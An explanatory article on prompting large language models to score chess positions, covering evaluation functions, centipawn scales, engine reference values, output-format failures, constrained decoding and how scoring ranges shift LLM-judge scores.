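# Large language models as numerical evaluators of board positions

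## What it means to put a number on a board position

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue text from very large amounts of it. A user can describe a chess position to such a model and ask for a number, within stated bounds, for how good the position is for one side. A general-purpose model that does this without being trained for the task is a prompted evaluator. Researchers collect these numbers to test how well a model understands a game, to guide programs that search through possible moves, and to label data for training other models. Most of the direct evidence comes from chess, where specialised programs provide a number for comparison. There is less work on the Game of the Amazons, Gomoku and newly invented grid games.

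Chess programs have used scores of this kind since the 1950s, and most of the difficulties in interpreting a language model's score predate language models.

### Why game programs need an evaluation function

An evaluation function assigns a number to a position to express how good it is for one side. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) explains why a chess program needs one. Chess has no dice and no hidden information, so every position falls into one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. An exact evaluation function would return +1, −1 or 0 for these classes, respectively. A machine with such a function could play perfectly by looking only one move ahead and choosing the legal move with the highest value. An exact rule is known for Nim, a game of taking matches from piles, but not for chess.

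The other route to perfect play is to follow every line to the end of the game and work backwards. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves and 10^120 variations over a forty-move game. A machine checking one variation per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

Shannon's way out was to stop after a few moves and estimate. The paper's sample formula counts several features for each side, subtracts Black's count from White's, multiplies each difference by a weight and adds up the results:

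| Feature counted | Weight, in pawns |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn | −0.5 |
| Each legal move available | 0.1 |

The king's value of 200 outweighs everything else combined, so losing the king always decides the score. Shannon called the coefficients 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates and offered the whole formula only as an illustration.

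The program applies the formula at the end of each line of play and passes the results back, assuming that White picks the highest number and Black the lowest. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies lead to +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. The formula gives sensible answers only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, a count of the pieces is useless because White is a queen ahead for only one turn.

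An exact evaluation function has only three values, for a win, a draw and a loss, while an approximate one has a nearly continuous range. Shannon thought this range was appropriate because a player who is a queen ahead has an easy win and a player who is one pawn ahead may have a very hard one, a difference that would not exist between two perfect players.

### Writing down the position and the score

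Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN) is the usual way to give a chess position to a program, and many researchers give it to language models too. It packs everything about the current position into one line. Here is an ending in which White has a rook and a bishop against a lone rook:

`4k3/R7/8/4K3/4B3/8/4r3/8 w - - 0 1`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `4k3/R7/8/4K3/4B3/8/4r3/8` | The eight ranks from Black's side of the board to White's. Capitals are White's pieces, small letters Black's, and digits count empty squares. `4k3` means four empty squares, the black king, three empty squares. |
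| `w` | White is to move |
| `-` | Neither side may still castle |
| `-` | No pawn can make an en passant capture |
| `0` | Half-moves since the last capture or pawn move |
| `1` | Number of the current move |

Engines, the specialised programs that descend from Shannon's design, measure an advantage in centipawns (cp), or hundredths of a pawn. Shannon's formula gives White 3 pawns for the extra bishop here. White also has 21 legal moves, while Black would have 12 if it were Black's turn. This difference adds 0.9 pawns, for a total of +3.9 pawns, or +390 cp.

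The sign of a score depends on whose point of view the score takes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a study of six language models as chess evaluators, always uses White's, so a positive score favours White. *Zugwise* (2026), a system for reading handwritten chess scoresheets, uses that of the side to move, so the same advantage changes sign with each turn. A model that mixes up the two conventions can judge a position well and still return a score with the wrong sign. Forced mates also need a convention, because they have no natural value in pawns. *Zugwise* scores a mate in n moves as 10,000 − n for the winning side.

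### Three things a score can mean

The position above is a draw by the Cochrane defence, in which Black's rook pins the bishop against White's king. With so few pieces on the board, a computer can confirm the result exactly using an endgame tablebase. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) describes how programmers build these databases. They start from finished positions and work backwards until they know the result under best play of every position with a given number of pieces. That result, called the position's minimax value, is one thing a score can mean, and here it is 0.

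A score can also represent how people actually do from a position. The expected score is the average result between players of a stated strength, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. With rook and bishop against rook, it is above 0.5 for the side with the bishop, because defenders make mistakes. In *Rook and Bishop vs Rook*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler (2017) collected 686 decisive games with this ending between players whose ratings averaged above 2300, which is master level. In the 81 games he used for statistics, the ending began on average at move 69 and the defender had a lost position by move 90. The collection leaves out drawn games, so it can't provide a winning rate, but it shows strong players losing positions that they could have held.

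Dana Mackenzie defended this ending against an international master and later checked the game against a tablebase. At move 78, two moves kept the draw. One held king and rook together and led towards a standard defence. Mackenzie played the other, which made every later decision harder, and now calls it a blunder. Ten moves later the position was lost, with mate in 26, but the opponent missed the winning method and the game was drawn under the fifty-move rule. The tablebase gives both moves at move 78 the same value, although they left the defender with quite different practical chances.

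Finally, the score may imitate an engine's evaluation. *ChessQA* (2025), a set of chess questions for language models, contains a prompt of this kind. The model must choose which of −400, −200, 0, 200 and 400 is the evaluation, in centipawns from White's side, that Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, would give. The correct answer is whatever Stockfish reported. For the Cochrane position, a model imitating Shannon's formula should answer +390, and one imitating an engine with access to a tablebase should answer 0. A contributor to the forum thread *Which engine is best in winning drawn tablebases endgames?* points out that once an engine with tablebase access has established a draw, it cannot distinguish moves that make the opponent's defence hard from moves that make it easy.

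So one position can correctly receive a 0, an expected score above one half, and +390 cp. The gap is usually much smaller in ordinary play. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) examines the results of human games on the chess server Lichess from 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 scored within 10 cp of zero. After correction for the players' ratings, the results still leaned towards one side, typically by about two percentage points, and the lean reappeared among separate groups of players. An engine's zero is therefore a fair guide to human results in balanced openings, though it can be a poor one in technical endings.

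Prompts often ask for a "probability of winning", which in chess is also ambiguous because a draw may or may not count as half a win. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that the engine's networks counted it that way up to July 2019, so they predicted an expected score. Later networks predict wins, draws and losses separately. The distinction matters most where draws are common. In games that Stockfish played against itself at artificially limited strengths, reported in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026), White's share of wins fell from 51.0% at the weakest setting to 42.4% at the strongest. Because draws rose from 1.1% to 16.2%, White's expected score fell only from 53.4% to 51.8%.

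### From centipawns to a chance of winning

A centipawn score is not a probability, and turning it into one takes data from played games. The best-known conversion comes from Lichess:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × cp)) − 1)

This simplifies to 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × cp)), an S-shaped logistic curve. The constant sets how steeply the curve climbs.

| Score | e^(−0.00368208 × cp) | Win% |
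|---|---|---|
| +100 cp | 0.692 | 59.1 |
| +300 cp | 0.331 | 75.1 |
| −450 cp | 5.243 | 16.0 |

Because the curve flattens at both ends, the same centipawn loss changes a player's chances less when either side is already far ahead. A 300 cp mistake in a level position lowers them from 50% to about 25%, while the same mistake from +1,000 lowers them by fewer than five percentage points. The result makes more sense as an expected score than as a chance of winning, which is what Lichess calls it, because the formula gives each side 50% at 0 cp and leaves no room for draws.

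The curve also depends on whose games it is based on. Lichess used games between players rated 2300 on its own server, and a post on the site, *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, argues that the curve underestimates how often grandmasters win from a given advantage in slow games. But stronger play does not always make the curve steeper. According to *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025), a player with a lead of at least 100 cp after 40 half-moves wins about 71% of human games but only 59% of games between engines.

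Stockfish uses a different conversion. Its developers define +100 cp as the advantage at which the engine wins half its games against a copy of itself. At 0 cp, nearly all such games end in draws. If it draws nearly all the games it doesn't win at +100 cp, its expected score there is about 0.75, compared with 0.59 under the Lichess formula.

The developers also adjust the unit from time to time. Next Chess Move (NCM), a site that tests new versions of the engine, reproduces one such change in *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026). After an analysis of about two million games, the developers rescaled the output so that a score of 78 cp became roughly 100 cp. The engine plays exactly as before, but an average error of 100 cp on the old scale becomes about 128 cp on the new one. Error figures for language models are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same scale.

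### How a language model produces the number

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or short groups of digits. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model therefore produces a score of −135 in several steps, perhaps a minus sign and then the digits. If the answer must be a bare number, that first token already determines which side the score favors, before the model has produced any digits.

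A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. At temperature 1, it draws tokens with the probabilities the model computed, and lower temperatures shift probability toward the likelier tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.3 changes them to about 79% and 21%, and at a temperature of 0 the software always picks the first. At any temperature above 0, the same prompt can produce different scores, so a single reply is one sample from a range of possible replies.

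The model may also write before it answers. The *ChessQA* prompt tells it to consider likely moves for both sides, explain its reasoning step by step, and finish with the answer on its own line. Some models are specially trained to write their working in a separate space first. In either case the final number depends on the working, which gives the model more computation per answer but also more chances to make mistakes. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had language models, mostly at temperature 0.3, play against an opponent that moved at random. The 15 models with a separate reasoning phase won 45.4% of their games on average, and the 29 without one won 0.7%. That gap overstates the difference in chess judgement, because the models without a reasoning phase lost 72% of their games by failing to follow the instructions.

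Stockfish, by contrast, calculates its number by search. It keeps an exact record of the board, generates the legal moves, and follows lines of play through millions of positions a second. It scores the positions where it stops with a small neural network and passes the best results back, much as Shannon proposed. A prompted evaluator has no move generator and no board apart from the text. It can examine a line of play only by producing more text, and nothing prevents that text from including an illegal move. Shannon's warning about exchanges therefore applies here. If the model is asked for an immediate number in the middle of a queen trade, it has only what its network has learned to anticipate. Researchers can attach an external search program to a language model, but then the program supplies the moves and the model supplies only judgements.

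### Why an engine's score is a reference and not the truth

Measuring a model's error requires a reference value to check its score against. In chess this is usually Stockfish's evaluation at a stated depth. In *PAWN*, a study of how much individual pieces are worth, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) call the output of Stockfish 17 at depth 20 "ground truth", a common term that is too strong for an engine's evaluation.

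Depth is nominally the number of half-moves the engine looks ahead. In a plain search, depth 20 would mean the engine had examined every line of 20 half-moves. Stockfish discards most moves early, searches doubtful ones less deeply and extends promising ones beyond the nominal limit. According to its documentation, version 15.1 at depth 50 considers on average about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves available at each half-move, so it can miss short mates that a plain search would find.

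Some of Stockfish's errors have been large. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) used an adapted version of the engine, now long obsolete, to show that chess on a five-by-five board is a draw, and found drawn positions that the engine scored as high as +6 pawns. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared Stockfish 15.1 with tablebases for endings of three to five pieces. Limited to a rating of 2850 and playing without search, the engine chose a move that gave up the win in 1.47% of won positions and the draw in 1.67% of drawn ones. A search of up to 400 positions cut the errors substantially in the four groups of positions where they tried it. These settings were deliberately weak, and an engine at full strength does much better.

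Stockfish can also give different scores to equivalent positions. Hu and colleagues report that Méndez and others tested the engine on more than 40,000 positions and equivalent versions of them, such as mirror images, and found differing scores at depth 10. Martin and others later repeated the test with deeper searches and found the engine much more consistent. Hu and colleagues used Stockfish 16.1 at depth 10 to build their own mirrored and rotated pairs, so they kept only pairs whose two scores were within 80 centipawns of each other. A language model's score that differs from a shallow engine score by a few dozen centipawns may therefore be no less accurate than the engine's, but a difference of several hundred is much harder to attribute to engine error.

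Exact values are known only for games, or parts of games, that someone has solved. In chess, these are positions with at most seven pieces, which tablebases list as a win, a draw or a loss rather than as a centipawn score.

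## Whether the reply is a usable score

A reply must contain a score before its accuracy can be judged. A reply complies with the requested format if a program can read it as a score of the requested kind. It can fail at several points before that, or pass every formal check and still be useless, so the requirements are ordered in steps.

Suppose a program asks for a JSON object, a piece of text with named fields inside braces. The object must have a field `centipawn_white` with a number from −10,000 to 10,000, from White's point of view. White is a pawn ahead, and a good answer would be about +110. These invented replies each fail at a different rung:

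| Rung | Faulty reply | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A reply arrives | (nothing) | The model ran out of tokens |
| 2. It parses | `White is better, about +110` | Prose, not JSON |
| 3. It has the required fields | `{"evaluation": 110}` | Wrong field name |
| 4. The number is in range | `{"centipawn_white": 45000}` | Too large |
| 5. It takes the right point of view | `{"centipawn_white": -110}` | Score for Black, who is to move |
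| 6. The input deserved a number | `{"centipawn_white": 110}` | The board had no black king |

A program can check the first four rungs without knowing any chess, but it cannot detect a wrong sign or an impossible board from the reply alone.

The outcome also depends on how the program extracts the score from the text. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) used three rules to extract final numbers from the same set of answers by the model Qwen3-8B to 1,319 school maths problems. Measured accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37% depending on the rule. The best rule in that test was to take the last number in the text, but it would read "about +110, looking 12 half-moves ahead" as a score of 12.

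### How Hu and colleagues asked for scores

Hu and colleagues recorded what happened to every query in their study of chess evaluation, which they first posted in December 2025 and revised in 2026. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat (version V3.2-Exp), Kimi K2 Turbo and Grok 4.1 Fast, all now about a year old. Each model received seven test sets of 500 items:

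| Test set | Each item | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Colour swap | A position and its copy with the two sides exchanged | 1,000 |
| Rotation | A pawnless position and its copy turned by 180° | 1,000 |
| Mirror | A position and its left–right reflection | 1,000 |
| One move apart | Two positions separated by one legal move | 1,000 |
| Format | A position in FEN and the same position in words | 1,000 |
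| Forced move | A position with only one legal move | 500 |
| Illegal | A position that breaks the rules of chess | 500 |

That makes 6,000 queries per model. The researchers sent each one through the provider's API at temperature 0, with limits of 8,000 output tokens and 120 seconds. They retried up to three times if the API reported an error or the reply did not parse. They counted each input once, so the results don't show how much a model's answer varies between runs.

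Only Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned before answering, because that was its default. Grok 4.1 Fast also comes in a version that reasons first, but in a preliminary test that version spent 33,107 tokens on reasoning before an answer of only 123 tokens. The researchers therefore switched to the version without reasoning to limit cost and delay.

Their prompt sets out a procedure. The model should first validate the FEN, looking for faults such as two kings of one colour or pawns on the first or eighth rank. If the position is legal, it should consider material, king safety and immediate threats from the point of view of the side to move, then convert its judgement to White's. The reply must be a single JSON object with three fields:

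- `centipawn_white`, the score from White's point of view;
- `win_probability_white`, a decimal between 0 and 1;
- `error`, an explanation if something is wrong, and otherwise null.

For an illegal position both numbers must be null, JSON's marker for an empty value. The model may also return null for a legal position if it is uncertain.

This prompt gives −10,000 to +10,000 as the "typical range" for the score but asks for values such as +30,000 or −30,000 when one side can force mate. A program therefore can't reject 30,000 as out of range and has to treat it as a claim of forced mate. Null can mean either that the board is illegal or that the model is uncertain, and only the text in `error` shows which.

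The prompt also requires the model to complete the checklist silently and begin its reply with an opening brace. Five of the six models had no separate reasoning phase, so they had nowhere to write out the checks. If they followed the order of the fields, they wrote a number or a null before writing anything about what might be wrong with the board.

### Why some calls returned nothing

A failed call is an input that still had no readable answer after four attempts.

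| Model | Failed calls out of 6,000 | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, DeepSeek Chat, Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 each | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | Output that did not parse |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 144 | Token limit reached with no answer |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 455 | 452 rate limits, 3 timeouts |

Badly formed text accounts for 3 failures in 36,000 queries. All three came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only model for which the researchers described the format in the instructions instead of switching on a JSON setting in the API. Three failures are too few to show that this difference caused them.

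Kimi K2 Turbo's failures reflect the provider's traffic limits and are no evidence about the model's chess. Gemini 2.5 Flash's are harder to classify, because a token limit can strongly affect a result. In Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B solved 0.08% of the school maths problems with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. When Verma turned on the model's reasoning phase with a total limit of 256 tokens, the model used them all on reasoning and never reached an answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a far higher limit, and raising it further might have let many of the 144 failed calls return an answer, but a model that needs more than 8,000 tokens for one position uses a lot of computation for an evaluator.

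### Numbers for impossible positions

The last test is whether the model returns null for an illegal position. All 500 illegal positions fail the validity check in python-chess, a standard chess programming library. Any numerical reply counts as a failure.

| Model | Share rejected | Gave a number | Gave null | No readable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 20 | 480 | 0 |
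| GPT-5.1 | 90.0% | 50 | 450 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.2% | 104 | 396 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 74.0% | 89 | 370 | 41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.6% | 222 | 278 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 44.2% | 279 | 221 | 0 |

One of the positions has a white pawn on g1, which is impossible because White's pawns start on the second rank and only move forward. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned null and named the fault and the square. GPT-5.1 gave +250, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 0 and Grok 4.1 Fast gave +950. DeepSeek Chat returned +10,000 with a win probability of 1.0 and no error. Its reply parses, has all three fields and stays within the typical range, so inspecting the reply alone would not reveal that the score is meaningless. Checking it against Stockfish would not reveal this either, because Stockfish returned +511 for the same FEN.

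Some of the illegal positions are less blatant. Hu and colleagues generated them from six patterns, four of which produce obvious faults: two white kings, no black king, a white pawn on the first rank, or six ranks full of pawns. The other two patterns, which account for 148 positions, were meant to produce impossible checks and invalid en passant squares, but 90 of these positions lack the intended fault. Nearly all of those 90 are illegal because the castling rights or the en passant square don't fit the pieces, a clerical slip that a human player might ignore and still judge the position sensibly. Such slips don't explain all the numbers the weakest models gave. Even if DeepSeek Chat gave numbers to all 148 of these positions, at least 131 of its 279 numbers went to boards with one of the obvious faults.

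A model that always returned null would have a rejection rate of 100%, so the rate on illegal boards needs to be compared with the rate on legal ones. The colour-swap set allows this comparison because all 1,000 of its positions are legal. Among the three models with no failed calls, GPT-5.1 returned null for 2.2% of those positions, DeepSeek Chat for 2.4% and Grok 4.1 Fast for 15.8%. GPT-5.1 separated legal from illegal boards well. DeepSeek Chat seldom declined anything, and Grok 4.1 Fast declined many legal positions while accepting almost half of the illegal ones. Null answers were much more common still on rotated boards, and most of them included the incorrect claim that the position was illegal.

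These figures describe the services and not just the models, because a provider could filter out impossible boards before they reach the model, and the researchers had no way to check. Anyone can filter chess boards the same way with python-chess, which catches all 500 positions before any paid query is sent.

A model can return a score of about the right size with the wrong sign. In one colour-swap pair, Stockfish scored the original position at −447 centipawns and the swapped position at +425. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned −450 for both, which is almost exactly right for the original but has the wrong sign for the swapped position. Kimi K2 Turbo made the same mistake, returning −280 for both. The replies contain no explanation, so it is unclear whether the models confused the point of view or misread the board. A program that received only the second reply could not tell from it that the sign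 was wrong.

### What JSON mode and constrained decoding guarantee

Providers offer two settings that make replies easier for a program to read. JSON mode ensures that the reply is valid JSON but, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), not that it follows a particular schema, the list of fields and data types that the program expects. For example, `{"evaluation": 110}` would pass even if the program expected a different field name. The newer setting, structured outputs, also enforces the schema. Without it, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, even careful prompting can result in faults such as broken syntax, missing fields and inconsistent data types.

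Structured outputs rely on constrained decoding. At each step, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid reply, sets the probability of all others to zero and scales up the rest so that they add to 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as

P_C(s) = P(s) / Z for an allowed token s, and 0 for any other,

where P(s) is the model's own probability for the token and Z is the total probability of all allowed tokens. Here is an invented example of the token that follows `"centipawn_white":`

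| Next token | Model's probability | Number or null allowed | Only a number allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| minus sign | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| `1` | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| `null` | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| `about` | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| quotation mark | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

In the third column Z is 0.80, so the probability of each allowed token is multiplied by 1.25. In the last column Z is 0.60, and the model can no longer decline. With no null in the schema, every board gets a number, including the illegal position with a pawn on g1.

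Constrained decoding ensures the second and third rungs but not the first, because, as OpenAI's *Structured outputs* warns, a safety refusal or a token limit can still leave a reply that doesn't match the schema. The fourth depends on the provider. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* states that the feature doesn't support numerical constraints, and AWS, Amazon's cloud service, doesn't support minimum and maximum values in its version either. AWS does allow a fixed list of permitted values, so it can enforce a scale of five scores, but a program has to check that a score falls between −10,000 and 10,000.

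No schema can guarantee the last two rungs. Verma measured a similar gap in tool calls, where a model must choose a function and fill in its arguments. Enforcing the schema raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid replies from 84.5% to 100%, but its share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Two other models already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcement left their accuracy unchanged. When no function was appropriate, one of these models, Mistral-7B, correctly made no call only 46% of the time. Calling a function in such cases closely resembles scoring an illegal board.

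### Whether a strict format makes the answer worse

Some researchers argue that a strict format also makes the model's judgement worse. The request for the format may cause this by changing how the model approaches the problem, or the mask may cause it by removing tokens the model would have chosen.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it, using maths, science and logic problems. Six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, averaged 61.5% when they answered freely, 57.3% when asked for a format, and 55.7% when the software also enforced it. Most of the loss came from the request. Three newer closed models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, lost nothing on average from the request alone, so JSON is unlikely to explain Grok 4.1 Fast's poor results in chess.

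Verma found the reverse on school maths. Asking for JSON changed the accuracy of three models by between −3.4 and +5.7 percentage points, whereas the mask lowered it by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Lee and colleagues' figures are averages and they too found a model that did much worse under the mask. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59.4 points on maths when the software enforced XML, another text format, and only 2.7 when the prompt requested it. Under the mask it filled the answer field with placeholder text. The average loss from a mask seems to be small, but an individual model can lose a great deal.

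Nguyen and colleagues offer a proof that the mask should do no harm if the model's reasoning is fixed and the schema allows the correct answer. The probability of producing that answer under the mask is its original probability divided by the product of the Z values at each step. Each Z is at most 1, so the probability can only stay the same or rise. In their experiments with open models, enforcing the schema matched or beat free generation with the same prompt and format, with gains of up to 17.4% when the schema also excluded impossible answers.

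Both assumptions can fail for board scores. If the mask covers the whole reply, it can also alter the reasoning, and the proof no longer applies. If the position is illegal and the schema doesn't allow null, the correct answer has zero probability. The proof also covers only the chance of an exactly correct answer, whereas a centipawn score is judged by its distance from the reference value. A mask that turns a null into a wild guess can increase the average error.

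Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, attributes the loss of accuracy from structured output to how close a model already is to its limits. On hard competition maths, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% with free reasoning and 88.7% with a detailed JSON format, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Much of Haiku's drop came from replies that hit the token limit, which may be why Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the token limit. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) identifies the main worry for small models as a "wrong answer, valid schema", which is also the hardest kind of error for a program to detect.

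Fan's comparison of API settings comes closest to testing a bare request for a score. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the competition maths problems with free reasoning and 51% in JSON mode, a difference that could be chance. When the API forced it to submit its answer as a function call, it wrote no working and solved 10%. Hu and colleagues' prompt similarly leaves no room for working, at least for the five models without a reasoning phase. Judging a chess position may depend less on written working, so the loss there could be much smaller.

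The usual remedy is to let the model reason first and format its answer afterwards. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then convert the answer in a second call, which significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a way to do this in one call by applying the mask only after the model has finished reasoning. Every reply was valid, and the method used 5 to 20 extra tokens.

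### What a program does with a bad reply

Some replies will still not be usable scores, so the program needs a rule for them. In this invented example, White is losing and has three possible moves. The program requests a score for the position after each move and plays the move with the highest score.

| Move | Reference value | First reply | Reply after a retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −180 | −150 | – |
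| B | −900 | unreadable | −400 |
| C | −260 | −220 | – |

| Policy for B | Move played | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | A | 35 cp |
| Retry | A | 190 cp |
| Replace it with 0 | B | 323 cp |
| Replace it with −10,000 | A | 3,057 cp |

The model and its readable replies are the same throughout. The seemingly neutral default of 0 makes the unreadable move look best here, so the program plays a blunder. If White were winning, the same default would make the program avoid B even when B was the strongest move. Dropping the reply gives the lowest error because it leaves out the position that the model judged least accurately.

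The treatment of failed calls changes a ranking in Hu and colleagues' results. Kimi K2 Turbo rejected 74.0% of all 500 illegal positions, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 79.2%. Leaving out Kimi's 41 failed calls raises its figure to 80.6% and puts it ahead. Dropping these calls is reasonable because they failed on a rate limit, which has little to do with the position on the board. Dropping failed calls is riskier for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose token-limit failures may be concentrated in positions that need long analysis.

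Retrying works best for temporary faults, such as a busy server. At temperature 0, an identical request will usually return the same faulty text. At higher temperatures, retrying can cause errors if the program treats null as a fault, because the model may eventually return a number for an impossible board.

Unlimited retries can also stop a program altogether. *LLM-Gomoku* (Wang, 2025) describes a program that uses DeepSeek-V2.5 to play Gomoku, a game in which players try to line up five stones. The model often chose occupied squares, and asking again until it chose a free one led to endless loops and crashes as the board filled up. Wang solved this by having the program list the legal squares around the model's suggestion, ask the model to score each one, and play the square with the highest score.

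Kolasani and colleagues instead gave a model up to ten steps to make each chess move and three attempts at each step to give a valid instruction. A model that used up either allowance lost the game. These two kinds of failure ended 24.4% of games for models with a reasoning phase, so even the stronger group's results partly measure how well the models follow instructions. The researchers excluded games with timeouts when the opponent moved at random, because they wanted to analyse the models' behaviour, and included them when the opponent was a chess engine, to reflect real use.

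## How the scoring range and the wording change the number

A prompt for a score has to state a range, and the choice can seem arbitrary. A 0.7 on a range from 0 to 1, a 7 on a range from 0 to 10 and a +2 on a range from −5 to 5 all lie 70% of the way up, and one formula converts them all to a common scale:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Scores can be converted exactly from one range to another, but the ranges are interchangeable only if the model would answer 0.7, 7 and +2 for the same item. The best evidence on this comes from models that grade written answers, and their scores often don't match across ranges after conversion.

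### The same answers on thirteen ranges

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 questions and requests from six benchmarks in maths, science, programming, instruction-following and open-ended chat, then graded each of its answers on thirteen scoring ranges. The prompt asked for a single number covering correctness, completeness and quality, and only the two ends of the range changed.

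After rescaling to 100 points, 14.2% of the scores from the other twelve ranges differed by more than 10 points from those given on a range from 0 to 5, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Some ranges did much worse than others. The last column covers Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult open-ended requests.

| Range | Scores that moved by more than 10 points | Change in average score on Arena-Hard |
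|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 9.6% | −4.1 |
| 0 to 100 | 10.7% | −4.1 |
| −5 to 5 | 11.3% | +0.2 |
| 0 to 1 | 15.6% | −2.5 |
| 3 to 15 | 15.7% | −3.1 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 19.4% | −9.1 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 24.0% | −7.5 |

The average score can stay nearly the same while many individual scores change. On a test of following instructions, using a range from −5 to 5 lowered the average by only 1.2 points, but 21.4% of the individual scores moved by more than 10. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, since Kim and colleagues don't report how much scores change when the same range is used twice. But that variation can't explain why 9.6% of scores moved with one range and 24.0% with another.

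Scores also changed more often on tasks where the judge had to assess quality (19.9% of scores on average) than on tasks where the answer could be checked as right or wrong (11.8%). These averages include two additional benchmarks, one of real user queries and one of writing tasks.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models score 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical scores and falls if one side consistently scores higher. The correlation between the average human and the average model was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on the 0 to 10 scale and 0.840 on the 0 to 100 scale. These differences are small, and the best scale depended on the task. It was 0 to 100 for judging how similar two sentences are and 0 to 10 for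 open-ended chat. A model's agreement with itself across the three scales averaged 0.95 for detecting toxic text but only 0.74 for open-ended chat.

### Why a judge stops at 7.0 when the maximum is 7.2

Kim and colleagues found that the raw scores explained much of the range's effect. On a range from 0 to 5, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum in 78.9% of cases. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, in 58.5% of cases. Rescaled to 0–100, a score of 7.0 becomes 100 × (7.0 − 6.2) / 1.0 = 80, so an answer that would probably have received the maximum on the first range scores 20 points lower on the second. After rescaling, 81.5% of scores from the 6.2 to 7.2 range differed by more than 10 points from those given on a range from 0 to 100. For a range from 6.0 to 7.0, which is just as narrow but has a round maximum, only 16.0% differed by that much.

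An awkward maximum doesn't always cause this. On a range from 1.3 to 2.04, the judge used 2.04 more than any other score, and when it gave 2.0 instead, the loss was only about 5 points. The size of the loss depends on whether there is a number just inside the range that the judge tends to pick, and how far that number is from the edge. Widening the range helps because the same gap is then a smaller part of the range. With the minimum fixed at 0.74, 16.0% of scores moved when the maximum was 1.48, compared with 9.6% when it was 15.74.

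Kim and colleagues found that it also helps to tell the judge to give the highest number to a fully correct, perfect answer and the lowest to a completely incorrect one. On the range from 6.2 to 7.2, this instruction cut the share of maths scores that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, where "perfect" is a matter of opinion, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. Listing every permitted score, from 6.2 and 6.3 up to 7.2, lowered these shares less, to 25.4% for maths and 93.7% for Arena-Hard.

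The scoring range affects some judges much more than others. Kim and colleagues had seventeen models score 568 science and maths answers on two ranges, 0 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48. They also measured discrimination, the chance that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with a tie counting as half.

| Judge | Scores that moved by more than 10 points | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
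| Qwen3.7-Plus | 5.3% | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 0.934 |
| GPT-5-mini | 22.7% | 0.913 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.1% | 0.916 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 88.0% | 0.875 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1% | 0.696 |

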